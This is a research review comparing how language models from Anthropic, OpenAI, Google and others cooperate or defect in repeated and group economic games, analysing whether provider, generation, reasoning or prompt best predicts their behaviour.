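Provider accounts for 2% of the variation among these 14 models, and generation for less than 1%. The interaction between them accounts for 40%, and the remaining 57% is variation between models from the same company and series. This is very close to the invented case in which neither label predicts anything alone. Google's older models are all Flash models, while two of its three newer ones are Pro. But the change in tier can't fully explain Google's rise, because the Flash lineage rises by 48 points on its own.

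The table also uses these rates to test whether a model is more like its predecessor or its rivals. It covers the latest upgrade in five lineages and shows how far each prediction is from the newer model's rate, in percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are one another's rivals. For GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the rivals are each other and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prediction in the last column is the average rate of all the other models in the same test group.

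| Newer model | Predecessor | Rivals, average error | Average of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.9 | 28.9 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.4 | 17.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.5 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 32.2 | 42.0 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.3 | 33.8 | 28.2 |
| **Average** | **21.7** | **29.2** | **20.3** |

In direct play, a model's predecessor predicts its cooperation rate more accurately than its rivals do, which favours provider over generation. Most of that advantage comes from Claude, though. For the other four models, the average error is 26.6 points when predicting from predecessors and 29.3 when predicting from rivals. Guessing the average of the other models is at least as accurate as using the predecessor, as it was in the evolutionary data.

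An error of more than 20 points is too large for most practical purposes. A firm that had measured 50% cooperation in its current agent could expect anything from about 30% to 70% after an upgrade, and might well get a rate outside that range. It would probably learn more by testing the new model directly. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel studied over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Given a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios, their method explained on average 51% of the variation in behaviour it hadn't been given. That figure measures something different from the shares of variation between companies, so the two can't be compared, but running 5 to 10 scenarios is little work for a firm about to change the model that negotiates for it.

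### Cooperation depends on the opponent

The cheaper models played both one another and the fixed programs. Some of these models, such as GPT-5 Nano, almost always defect, and the frontier models never played against them. If a model cooperates mainly with opponents who cooperate, this difference in opponents lowers the cheaper models' cooperation rates.

Affonso reports how often each model cooperates right after its opponent cooperates and right after its opponent defects. The supplement also gives the number of rounds of each kind, which shows how cooperative the opponents were. The last column of the table is the average of the second and third columns, which estimates how often each model would have cooperated if its opponents had cooperated half the time.

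| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Opponents' cooperation | Reported rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 4% | 73% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 5% | 50% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 5% | 66% | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67% | 18% | 56% | 50% | 43% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11% | 3% | 32% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 0% | 52% | 36% | 32% |
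| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0% | 62% | 57% | 42% |

The adjustment cuts the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 31 points to 11. It also puts Haiku slightly ahead of GPT-5.4, which had seemed almost 9 points more cooperative. Across all 25 models, the gap between tiers (frontier models and the others) falls from 25 points to 11. The share of variation associated with tier falls from 36% to 17%, while the share associated with provider stays at 40%. Differences in opponents therefore seem to explain much of the apparent effect of tier, but not the differences between companies.

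The adjustment probably goes too far, because a model's own play partly determines how its opponents behave. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates more with a model that cooperates more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both played only fixed programs, but those programs cooperated with Claude in 73% of rounds and with GPT-5.3 in 53%. A cleaner test would compare all 25 models using only their matches against the fixed programs. Affonso has published the data, so this would require no new games.

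Affonso uses the same conditional rates to sort the models into types. A "strict reciprocator" cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. All six Anthropic models are strict reciprocators, but so are GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash are "unconditional defectors", which rarely cooperate whatever the opponent does. OpenAI and Google each have models of several types, so the types don't correspond neatly to providers either.

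The three Gemini 3 models count as "grudge-holders" because they cooperate less than 3% of the time after a defection. GPT-4.1 meets the same definition, cooperating 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The name is also misleading, because refusing to cooperate right after a defection doesn't by itself show a grudge. Tit for Tat always does this, but it cooperates again as soon as its opponent does. Identifying a grudge would require checking whether a model keeps defecting after its opponent has returned to cooperation.

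Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They asked each model 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so their results show how its choice depended on its own last move as well as its opponent's. GPT-4o cooperated only after both players had cooperated, so a single defection by either player would end its cooperation for good. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only when it had cooperated and its opponent had defected, and it cooperated again after both had defected.

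One of their results is hard to reconcile with Affonso's. Affonso found that LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22% of the time) than after its opponent cooperated (14%). In Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model always cooperated after mutual cooperation. Affonso pooled ten games and set the temperature to 1, while Pal and colleagues used a single game and settings that make answers more predictable. Either difference might matter, and LLaMA may also have misread one of the prompts.

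### What happens in the final round

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, and in research that Affonso cites, people cooperate in only about 10% to 20% of last rounds. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model cooperated at the start and end of the ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
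| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |

Affonso reports that Anthropic's frontier models maintain 57% cooperation in the final round. That is right for three of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls to 32%, which lowers the average for all four to 51%. Although Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 2 points in overall cooperation, their final-round difference is far too large to be chance variation between trials. An important behavior therefore changed between versions even at the most stable company in the study. A firm that tested Sonnet 4.5 in long relationships with suppliers would have learned little about how Sonnet 4.6 treats a supplier it will never deal with again.

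Overall rates also don't show how the gap between Google's two Pro models changes between rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates nearly twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro in round nine, but neither ever cooperates in round ten. GPT-4.1 behaves almost the same way, so last-round defection isn't unique to Google's models.

Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training may have made cooperation something its models value for its own sake, while the Gemini models cooperate only as long as it benefits them. The figures fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one in which some models don't take the end of the game into account. Pal and colleagues had five models play one another for ten rounds and told them the length in advance. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated in every round. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth.

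Four models from four companies cooperated in the final round, so Anthropic's training can hardly explain that cooperation. Pal and colleagues describe it as a failure to exploit the opponent. They also found that two OpenAI models behaved differently, with GPT-4o cooperating to the end and GPT-5 not. Google's models may differ too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round of Pal and colleagues' experiment and Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round of Affonso's. That comparison is less secure because the two experiments used different prompts and opponents.

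GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds, but in Affonso's study GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano defected almost constantly. The smaller models may be less cooperative, or the difference may come from the games and opponents. Nobody has yet reported all three models playing under the same conditions.

### How the models explain their moves

Affonso also tested whether models from the same company write similar text while choosing a move. Affonso counted the words in each text, gave more weight to words that are rare across the collection, and measured how far apart the models' typical texts were. The analysis used 41,520 texts, spread evenly over the 25 models and nine fixed programs. Affonso generated the programs' explanations, such as "I will cooperate".

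The average silhouette score across all companies was 0.001, so a model's text was typically no closer to text from its own company's models than to text from other companies' models. Anthropic was the exception. Its average was 0.48, so its models were about half as far from one another as from other companies' models. OpenAI averaged −0.60, so its models were about two and a half times as far from one another as from other companies' models. When Affonso removed Anthropic from the analysis, the average distance was the same within companies as between them.

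Anthropic's models used terms such as "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other companies' models. But similar explanations don't guarantee similar choices. Claude Haiku's text resembles that of the larger Claude models, but its cooperation rate is about 30 points lower. The method also picks up general writing habits, which a company's models may share even if they approach cooperation differently.

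Affonso analyses only visible text of at least 30 characters, so a model that reasons privately and then prints a single letter contributes nothing from that round. The cluster of Anthropic models has the same weakness as their cooperation rates, because it contains only versions 4.5 and 4.6, while OpenAI's models had several more releases in which to diverge. Text from 2024 Claude models would help to show whether the common style belongs to Anthropic or just to two neighbouring versions.

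## Do different studies rank the providers the same way?

Different studies rank the companies in different orders, so a company's name is not a reliable guide to how its models cooperate. Anthropic usually comes first or close to it, but OpenAI ranks above Google in some studies and below it in others. Some of these reversals come from testing different releases, and others from measuring different things.

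### OpenAI and Google across two generations

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested an older and a newer model from both OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini) and Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The models played the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma move by move, with the usual payoffs, and explained each choice before making it.

Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models the chance that a match would end after each round, but not how many rounds it would last, which rules out backward induction. Matches last about ten rounds on average with a 10% chance of ending and about four with a 25% chance.

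Each tournament began with 24 agents: two copies of each model and two of each of ten standard programs, including Tit for Tat. Every agent played every other agent in each of five phases, and after each phase the higher-scoring strategies gained copies. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

| Chance of ending each round | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o Mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
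|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80.9% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 85.2% |
| 25% | 80.2% | 87.1% | 47.3% | 76.8% |
| **Average** | **80.6%** | **87.4%** | **55.2%** | **81.0%** |

In this experiment, OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in both generations. But the gap shrank from 25 points to 6, because Google's rate rose by 26 points and OpenAI's by only 7. Provider accounts for 41% of the variation between the four averages, generation for 44%, and their interaction for 15%.

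The prediction test is clearer evidence for generation. Predicting a newer model's cooperation rate from the same company's older model gives an average error of 16 points, compared with 6 when predicting it from the other company's newer model. Knowing the company can therefore help rank two models correctly but still be less useful than knowing the generation for predicting how much each will cooperate.

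These results depend on matching the models by version step. Matching by release date would pair GPT-4o Mini, released in July 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, released two months earlier. Their rates differ by 32 points, which makes the provider look more important. The experiment has no OpenAI model as recent as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so their data can't show how much the rates would vary between runs. The 2-point gap between the newer models at 10% could easily be due to chance.

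### Do the "strategic fingerprints" persist?

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the companies' models have distinctive and persistent "strategic fingerprints", with Gemini ruthless and OpenAI's models trusting. A fingerprint is how often a model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the tournaments below, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated at least 98% of the time after mutual cooperation, but they differed in what they did after a defection.

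| Tournament | GPT-4o Mini, after being exploited | GPT-4o Mini, after exploiting | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after being exploited | Gemini 2.5 Flash, after exploiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending | 16% | 33% | 3% | 20% |
| 25% chance of ending | 19% | 56% | 2% | 13% |
| 10%, with a random player added in each phase | 23% | 45% | 11% | 19% |
| 10%, three companies' models | 47% | 32% | 9% | 16% |

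GPT-4o Mini was the more forgiving of the two models in every tournament. However, its rate of cooperating after being exploited rose from 16% to 47% between two tournaments with the same chance of ending but different opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros give fingerprints only for the newer models, so their results show that the difference between the two models persisted across tournaments, but not whether it persisted across generations of either company's models.

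OpenAI's other models don't share GPT-4o Mini's forgiving style. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found GPT-4 "rather unforgiving" towards an opponent that defected once and then cooperated, though it resumed cooperating when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. GPT-4o was equally strict in Pal and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5 Mini hardly cooperated with anyone in Affonso's. GPT-4o Mini looks more consistent across studies. In Affonso's games it cooperated after 18% of its opponents' defections, close to its rate in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament.

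In another tournament with the newer models, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Matches therefore lasted 1.3 rounds on average, too short for cooperation to raise a player's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o Mini in 95.7%. They had differed by only 2 percentage points when the chance of ending was 10%, so the gap between the companies depended almost entirely on the expected length of the game.

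The models' explanations suggest why. In the sample that Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed from this tournament, Gemini mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 explanations. It cooperated in only one of those 146 cases, where it had miscalculated the expected length as four rounds.

### Three companies in one tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran a tournament with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It started with four copies of each model, four of a random player and four of a program that infers an opponent's strategy from its moves. Each match had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

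| Model | Cooperation rate | Copies at the start | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.8% | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 95.7% | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 4 | 6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first in cooperation rate, with Google last, but Google ranks first in survival and OpenAI last. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated after 63% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it. It was more forgiving than GPT-4o Mini, but still ended with more copies than GPT-4o Mini did. It was also the oldest of the three models, more than a year older than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

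The number of surviving copies is a coarse measure. After each phase, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculate a strategy's new number of copies as

current copies × (its average score ÷ the average across strategies)²,

and then round to a whole number. A strategy with two copies therefore needs to score about 12% above average to reach three by this formula. When the newer models played at a 25% chance of ending, the population never changed at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this an equilibrium, but the rounding would also produce it if some strategies had a steady but modest advantage.

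### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes ranked Google above OpenAI for cooperation in the donor game, where one agent can give up some of its resources so that another receives a larger benefit. The recipient may never get a chance to repay the donor, but other agents can see how the donor has behaved and treat it accordingly. Cooperation in this game therefore depends on reputation, which is called indirect reciprocity, rather than on direct retaliation.

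Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably formed cooperative communities, especially when they could spend their own resources to punish others. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more cooperative over the generations of agents, and GPT-4o agents ended up defecting against each other. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

Model generation doesn't easily explain why Google ranked above OpenAI, because Payne and Alloui-Cros tested models of about the same age and got a different result. In their Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI released two months after GPT-4o. In the other study, Gemini 1.5 Flash looked more cooperative than GPT-4o. The difference between the games could be the reason, but GPT-4o is also larger than GPT-4o Mini, and the two studies measure different outcomes.

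In the 2025 evolutionary experiment by Willis and colleagues, the same Claude and GPT-4o models rank in the same order, but the gap is much smaller. Averaged over all conditions, 33% of Claude's runs ended in aggression, compared with 37% of GPT-4o's.

### Larger groups

In 2026, Willis and colleagues moved from pairs to groups. Models wrote strategies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds in the original experiments:

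- In the public goods game, each player can keep 1 point or put it into a pot, which doubles and is then split equally.
- In the collective risk dilemma, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group contributes. Anyone who doesn't contribute keeps an extra point.
- In the common pool resource game, players harvest from a stock that regrows, such as fish. If everyone takes the larger amount in the same round, nothing is left.

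Cooperation gets harder as groups grow. In a public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each point it puts in when there are four players, but one thirty-second when there are 64.

Zúñiga Bolívar credits this work with finding that newer models lead to worse outcomes for the group. The February 2026 version does make that claim, for agents that put individual gain first. It tested one model from each of six companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The differences it attributes to model age could therefore equally be due to company, size or reasoning.

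An older model like Mistral 7B can also look better just because it barely responds to an instruction to exploit others, and so does less harm when given one. Willis and colleagues measured how far each model's "exploitative" strategies differed from its "collective" ones. In the public goods game, the difference was 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 0.1 for Mistral. The revised paper drops the open models and compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, so it doesn't compare older models with newer ones.

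Willis and colleagues also measured welfare in groups whose members all used the same model. In the February version, the ranking depended on the instruction. When every user asked for exploitative strategies in the public goods game, Claude's groups earned the lowest possible payoff. When every user asked for collective strategies in the common pool resource game, only Claude's groups earned the maximum at every group size. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the collective risk dilemma with 16 or more players, partly because some of its strategies assumed a rota for contributing, which the prompt had ruled out, and punished anyone who didn't follow it.

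Both versions then simulate users who switch to models and attitudes that earn more. In the revised version, a user compares payoffs with another user and copies that user's choice with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β* × *gap*)),

where *gap* is the other user's payoff minus their own and *β* sets how strongly payoffs matter. In one round of the public goods game, a player who keeps the point earns exactly 1 point more than a contributor in the same group. With *β* = 1, a gap of that size gives a 73% chance of copying. If payoffs are equal, the chance is 50%.

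The next table shows the revised paper's results for simulations with 16 games per agent in each generation. Willis and colleagues found that these results differ little from their main ones. The company columns show each model's share of the final population, combining its collective and selfish strategies. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible outcome for the group, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Group size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Share with collective attitude | Welfare |
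|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 38% | 45% | 16% | 40% | 63% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 19% | 57% |
| Common pool | 4 | 8% | 84% | 8% | 54% | 90% |
| Public goods | 64 | 7% | 20% | 73% | 10% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 7% | 8% | 86% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 64 | 45% | 17% | 38% | 20% | 14% |

Each company's model is the most common in two of the six rows. Selfish strategies take over most of the population in the larger groups, and welfare falls sharply.

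A model's share of the population doesn't measure its cooperation. The ranking by cooperation also changes depending on whether the user asks for selfish or collective strategies. Of the three models, Google's Gemini had the most cooperative selfish strategies and the least cooperative collective strategies.

The two versions also report different results for the same Anthropic model. In the February simulations of the public goods game with 64 players, Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative strategies won all 100 runs. In the revised simulations, Claude's strategies made up only 7% of the population. Willis and colleagues changed the rival models, the wording of the attitudes and the rule for copying, so it is unclear from the results which change mattered.

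### Egoists and altruists

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, found two types of behaviour that correspond more closely to company. They placed 225 agents in nine neighbourhoods that hold 50 each. Agents do best when their neighbourhood is half full, and they prefer one slightly too crowded to one slightly too empty. An agent can therefore gain by moving to a fuller neighbourhood even if the move makes the whole population worse off.

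Li and colleagues call OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists", because they mostly acted in their own interest but could become more altruistic when agents shared a message board. They call Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek R1 "Altruistic Optimizers", which reached the best possible arrangement with or without the board. Without the board, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves helped the population without benefiting the agent that moved, compared with 0.3% for o1-mini and zero for o3-mini.

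OpenAI's two models fall into one type and DeepSeek's two into the other. This is weak evidence that the provider matters, because a random split of the six models into two groups of three would keep both pairs together one time in five. The models in each pair are also closely related. OpenAI released o1-mini and o3-mini within a few months of each other, and both DeepSeek models build on DeepSeek V3.

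Models of the same type could still behave quite differently. More than half of o3-mini's moves harmed the population while helping the agent or leaving it no worse off, compared with 15% of o1-mini's. With the message board, the welfare of o1-mini's population rose from 86% to 93% of the best possible level, while o3-mini's stayed at 86%. Some of the percentages may come from very few moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are what 13 moves would give if 7 were altruistic, 5 benefited everyone and 1 was of another kind.

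### The orders side by side

The table lists the companies from most to least cooperative by each study's own measure. For the evolutionary experiments, that means fewest aggressive endings.

| Study | Models | Game | Outcome | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Donor game | Cooperation after selection | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
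| Willis and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, written strategies | Aggressive endings | Anthropic, OpenAI (small gap) |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, older models | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, move by move | Cooperation rate | OpenAI, Google |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, newer models | GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Cooperation rate | OpenAI, Google |
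| Payne and Alloui-Cros, three companies | Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same | Cooperation rate | Anthropic and OpenAI level, then Google |
| Li and colleagues | o1-mini, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Choice of neighbourhood | Altruistic moves | Google, OpenAI |
| Willis and colleagues (2026, revised) | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | Three group dilemmas, written strategies | Cooperation rate | Google first with selfish prompts and last with collective ones |
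| Affonso, older models | GPT-4 and Gemini 2 series | Ten cooperation games, move by move | Cooperation rate | OpenAI, Google |
| Affonso, newer models | Claude 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 series | Same | Cooperation rate | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini | Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, written strategies | Aggressive endings | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

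Four rows rank all three companies on a single scale: the donor game, the three-company tournament, Affonso's newer models and Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. Anthropic ranks above Google in all four and comes first in three, if its 0.1-point lead over OpenAI in the three-company tournament counts. If four studies ranked three companies at random, they would agree at least this well about 27% of the time. The studies also aren't fully independent, since two of them tested Gemini 2.5 Flash.

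Some experiments show little difference between the companies. Almost every model cooperated throughout Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, and every recent model defected in the one-round dilemmas of *CoopEval*.

Meta's ranking is just as unclear. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) found that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 all cooperated more overall than people do in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. But in Affonso's games, the later LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated in only about 20% of its moves.

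New studies don't always test new models. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* appeared in October 2026 but uses small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. When players kept changing opponents, several of these models cooperated more than 80% of the time, compared with 28.5% for people. None of the studies in the table includes a model released since mid-2026, so the companies' current ranking is unknown.

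### What explains the reversals?

In direct play, OpenAI and Google switch places in the ranking because the releases tested differ, since Affonso gave the older and newer models the same games and prompts. GPT-4o Mini also cooperates more than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both Affonso's study and Payne and Alloui-Cros's.

Those models rank in the same order in both studies, but their cooperation rates differ widely. GPT-4o Mini's rate is 88% in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament and 50% in Affonso's games, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate falls from 85% to 29%. Affonso told the models when the game would end and had them play some opponents that almost always defect, either of which could lower cooperation. The gaps between studies, 38 points for GPT-4o Mini and 56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, are larger than the gaps between the two models, which are 3 points in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament and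 21 in Affonso's games.

The ranking of providers can reverse depending on which outcome is measured. In the three-company tournament, Google ranked last by cooperation rate but first by survival in the same matches.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results suggest that a provider's ranking depends on the game. The model had the lowest average share of aggressive endings in Zúñiga Bolívar's two-player experiment, where its aggressive strategies defected so consistently that they earned little even from each other. Yet its selfish strategies came to make up 66% of the population in the public goods game with 64 players and 79% in the collective risk dilemma. In a pair, a player can punish the opponent that defected. In the revised group games, players learn how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they can't punish a defector without punishing everyone. Constant defection can therefore succeed in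 large groups even when it fails in pairs.

Both experiments used the same model, so generation can't explain that contrast. But each of Zúñiga Bolívar's populations contained only one model, while Willis and colleagues mixed three, so GPT-5.4 Mini may also have benefited from rivals that were easier to exploit. Running the group simulations with GPT-5.4 Mini alone would show how much of its success depended on those rivals.

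The donor game and Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments rank the providers differently, and this disagreement has not been resolved. Testing GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash in both games would separate the effect of the game from that of model size, if all three models are still available.

The role of chance is hardest to judge when researchers ran an experiment only once. OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, which seems too consistent to be luck. But the tournaments cover only two pairs of models, and five of the seven used the same pair, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

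## Do reasoning, size, training or the prompt predict more than either label?

Whether a model reasons before it answers can change its cooperation by more than the typical gap between companies, and so can the wording of the prompt. The company and generation labels each combine several possible causes, because models from two companies, or from successive years at one company, may differ in size, training and reasoning. Experiments that vary one cause while holding the company fixed help to show which causes explain the differences between companies or generations.

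### Models with and without reasoning

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from five companies. Its title echoes research in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly than when they had time to reflect.

In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, a player can keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who then receives 200. In their public goods game, each of four players can keep 100 points or put them into a pot that doubles. Each model made each decision 100 times, without knowing whether it would meet the same players again. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

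| Company and models | Prisoner's dilemma, no reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, no reasoning | Public goods, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Alibaba (Qwen3-30B) | 100% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
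| **Average** | 79% | 23% | 76% | 23% |

Within a company, the reasoning model cooperated an average of 56 points less than the non-reasoning model in the prisoner's dilemma and 53 points less in the public goods game. When both or neither used reasoning, models from different companies differed by an average of 41 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 40 in the public goods game.

Company accounts for 43% of the variation in the prisoner's dilemma and 44% in the public goods game, but randomly shuffled company names would account for 44% on average. Reasoning accounts for 36% and 40%, compared with 11% expected by chance. Reasoning is therefore the better predictor here, although five pairs of models give only moderate evidence of a general effect (p = 0.06 and 0.03, paired t-tests).

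The effect of reasoning also varies greatly between companies. Li and Shirado tested two models with reasoning off and on. Turning it on lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 100% to 96%, and Qwen3-30B's from 100% to zero. These comparisons isolate reasoning better than the other pairs, which consist of separate models. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o, for example, and may have changed more than the reasoning.

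The effect of reasoning can easily look like a difference between companies if a study doesn't account for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 92 points more than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, but o1, also a reasoning model, cooperated 80 points less than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The OpenAI and Google models differ by 13 points when both reason and by 1 point when neither does.

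Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to write out a set number of reasoning steps before choosing. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with 15. The company, release and size stayed the same, so they can't explain the fall. Asking GPT-4o to review its first answer and decide again also reduced cooperation, by 57.7%. That result is weaker evidence about reasoning, because a request to reconsider may suggest that the first answer was wrong.

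In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in longer games. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups. Only one group let its members pay to reward or punish each other. The agents then decided how many tokens to put into their group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it.

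| Model | Reasoning | Average contribution (out of 20) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini | Low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini | Medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini | High effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 46.8 |

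OpenAI's reasoning models contributed an average of 4.8 fewer tokens than its two non-reasoning models. Non-reasoning models from different companies differed by an average of 2.9 tokens, so reasoning again made a larger difference than the company.

However, o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, which suggests that the amount of reasoning alone does not make a model selfish. Its payoffs fell, though, and at high effort the agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. They probably lost tokens by punishing each other. A punishment costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 at low effort to 0.88 at high effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the high-effort setting and o1-preview only once each, so those averages are uncertain.

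### Do newer models behave the same way?

Among newer models, the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning versions has mostly disappeared in the available tests. Affonso tested two models with extended reasoning in repeated games and found that it made little difference. In the one-round dilemmas of *CoopEval*, recent models defected with or without reasoning.

*CoopEval* doesn't list each model's cooperation rate as a number, but the rates follow from the average payoffs. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating therefore costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2, so a model's average payoff is

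1 + 2 × (its opponents' cooperation rate) − (its own cooperation rate).

Every model faced the same six opponents, including a copy of itself, without knowing which one it was playing. The next table gives the rates from this formula and a similar one for the public goods game. The rates are approximate because each pairing played only a few games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
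|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 14% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-30B (July 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's two models differ by 44 percentage points in how often they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, while the recent models from four companies all cooperate between zero and 14% of the time. In this experiment, a model's generation predicts its behaviour better than its provider does. But GPT-4o is the only older model, so its higher rate could be specific to that release.

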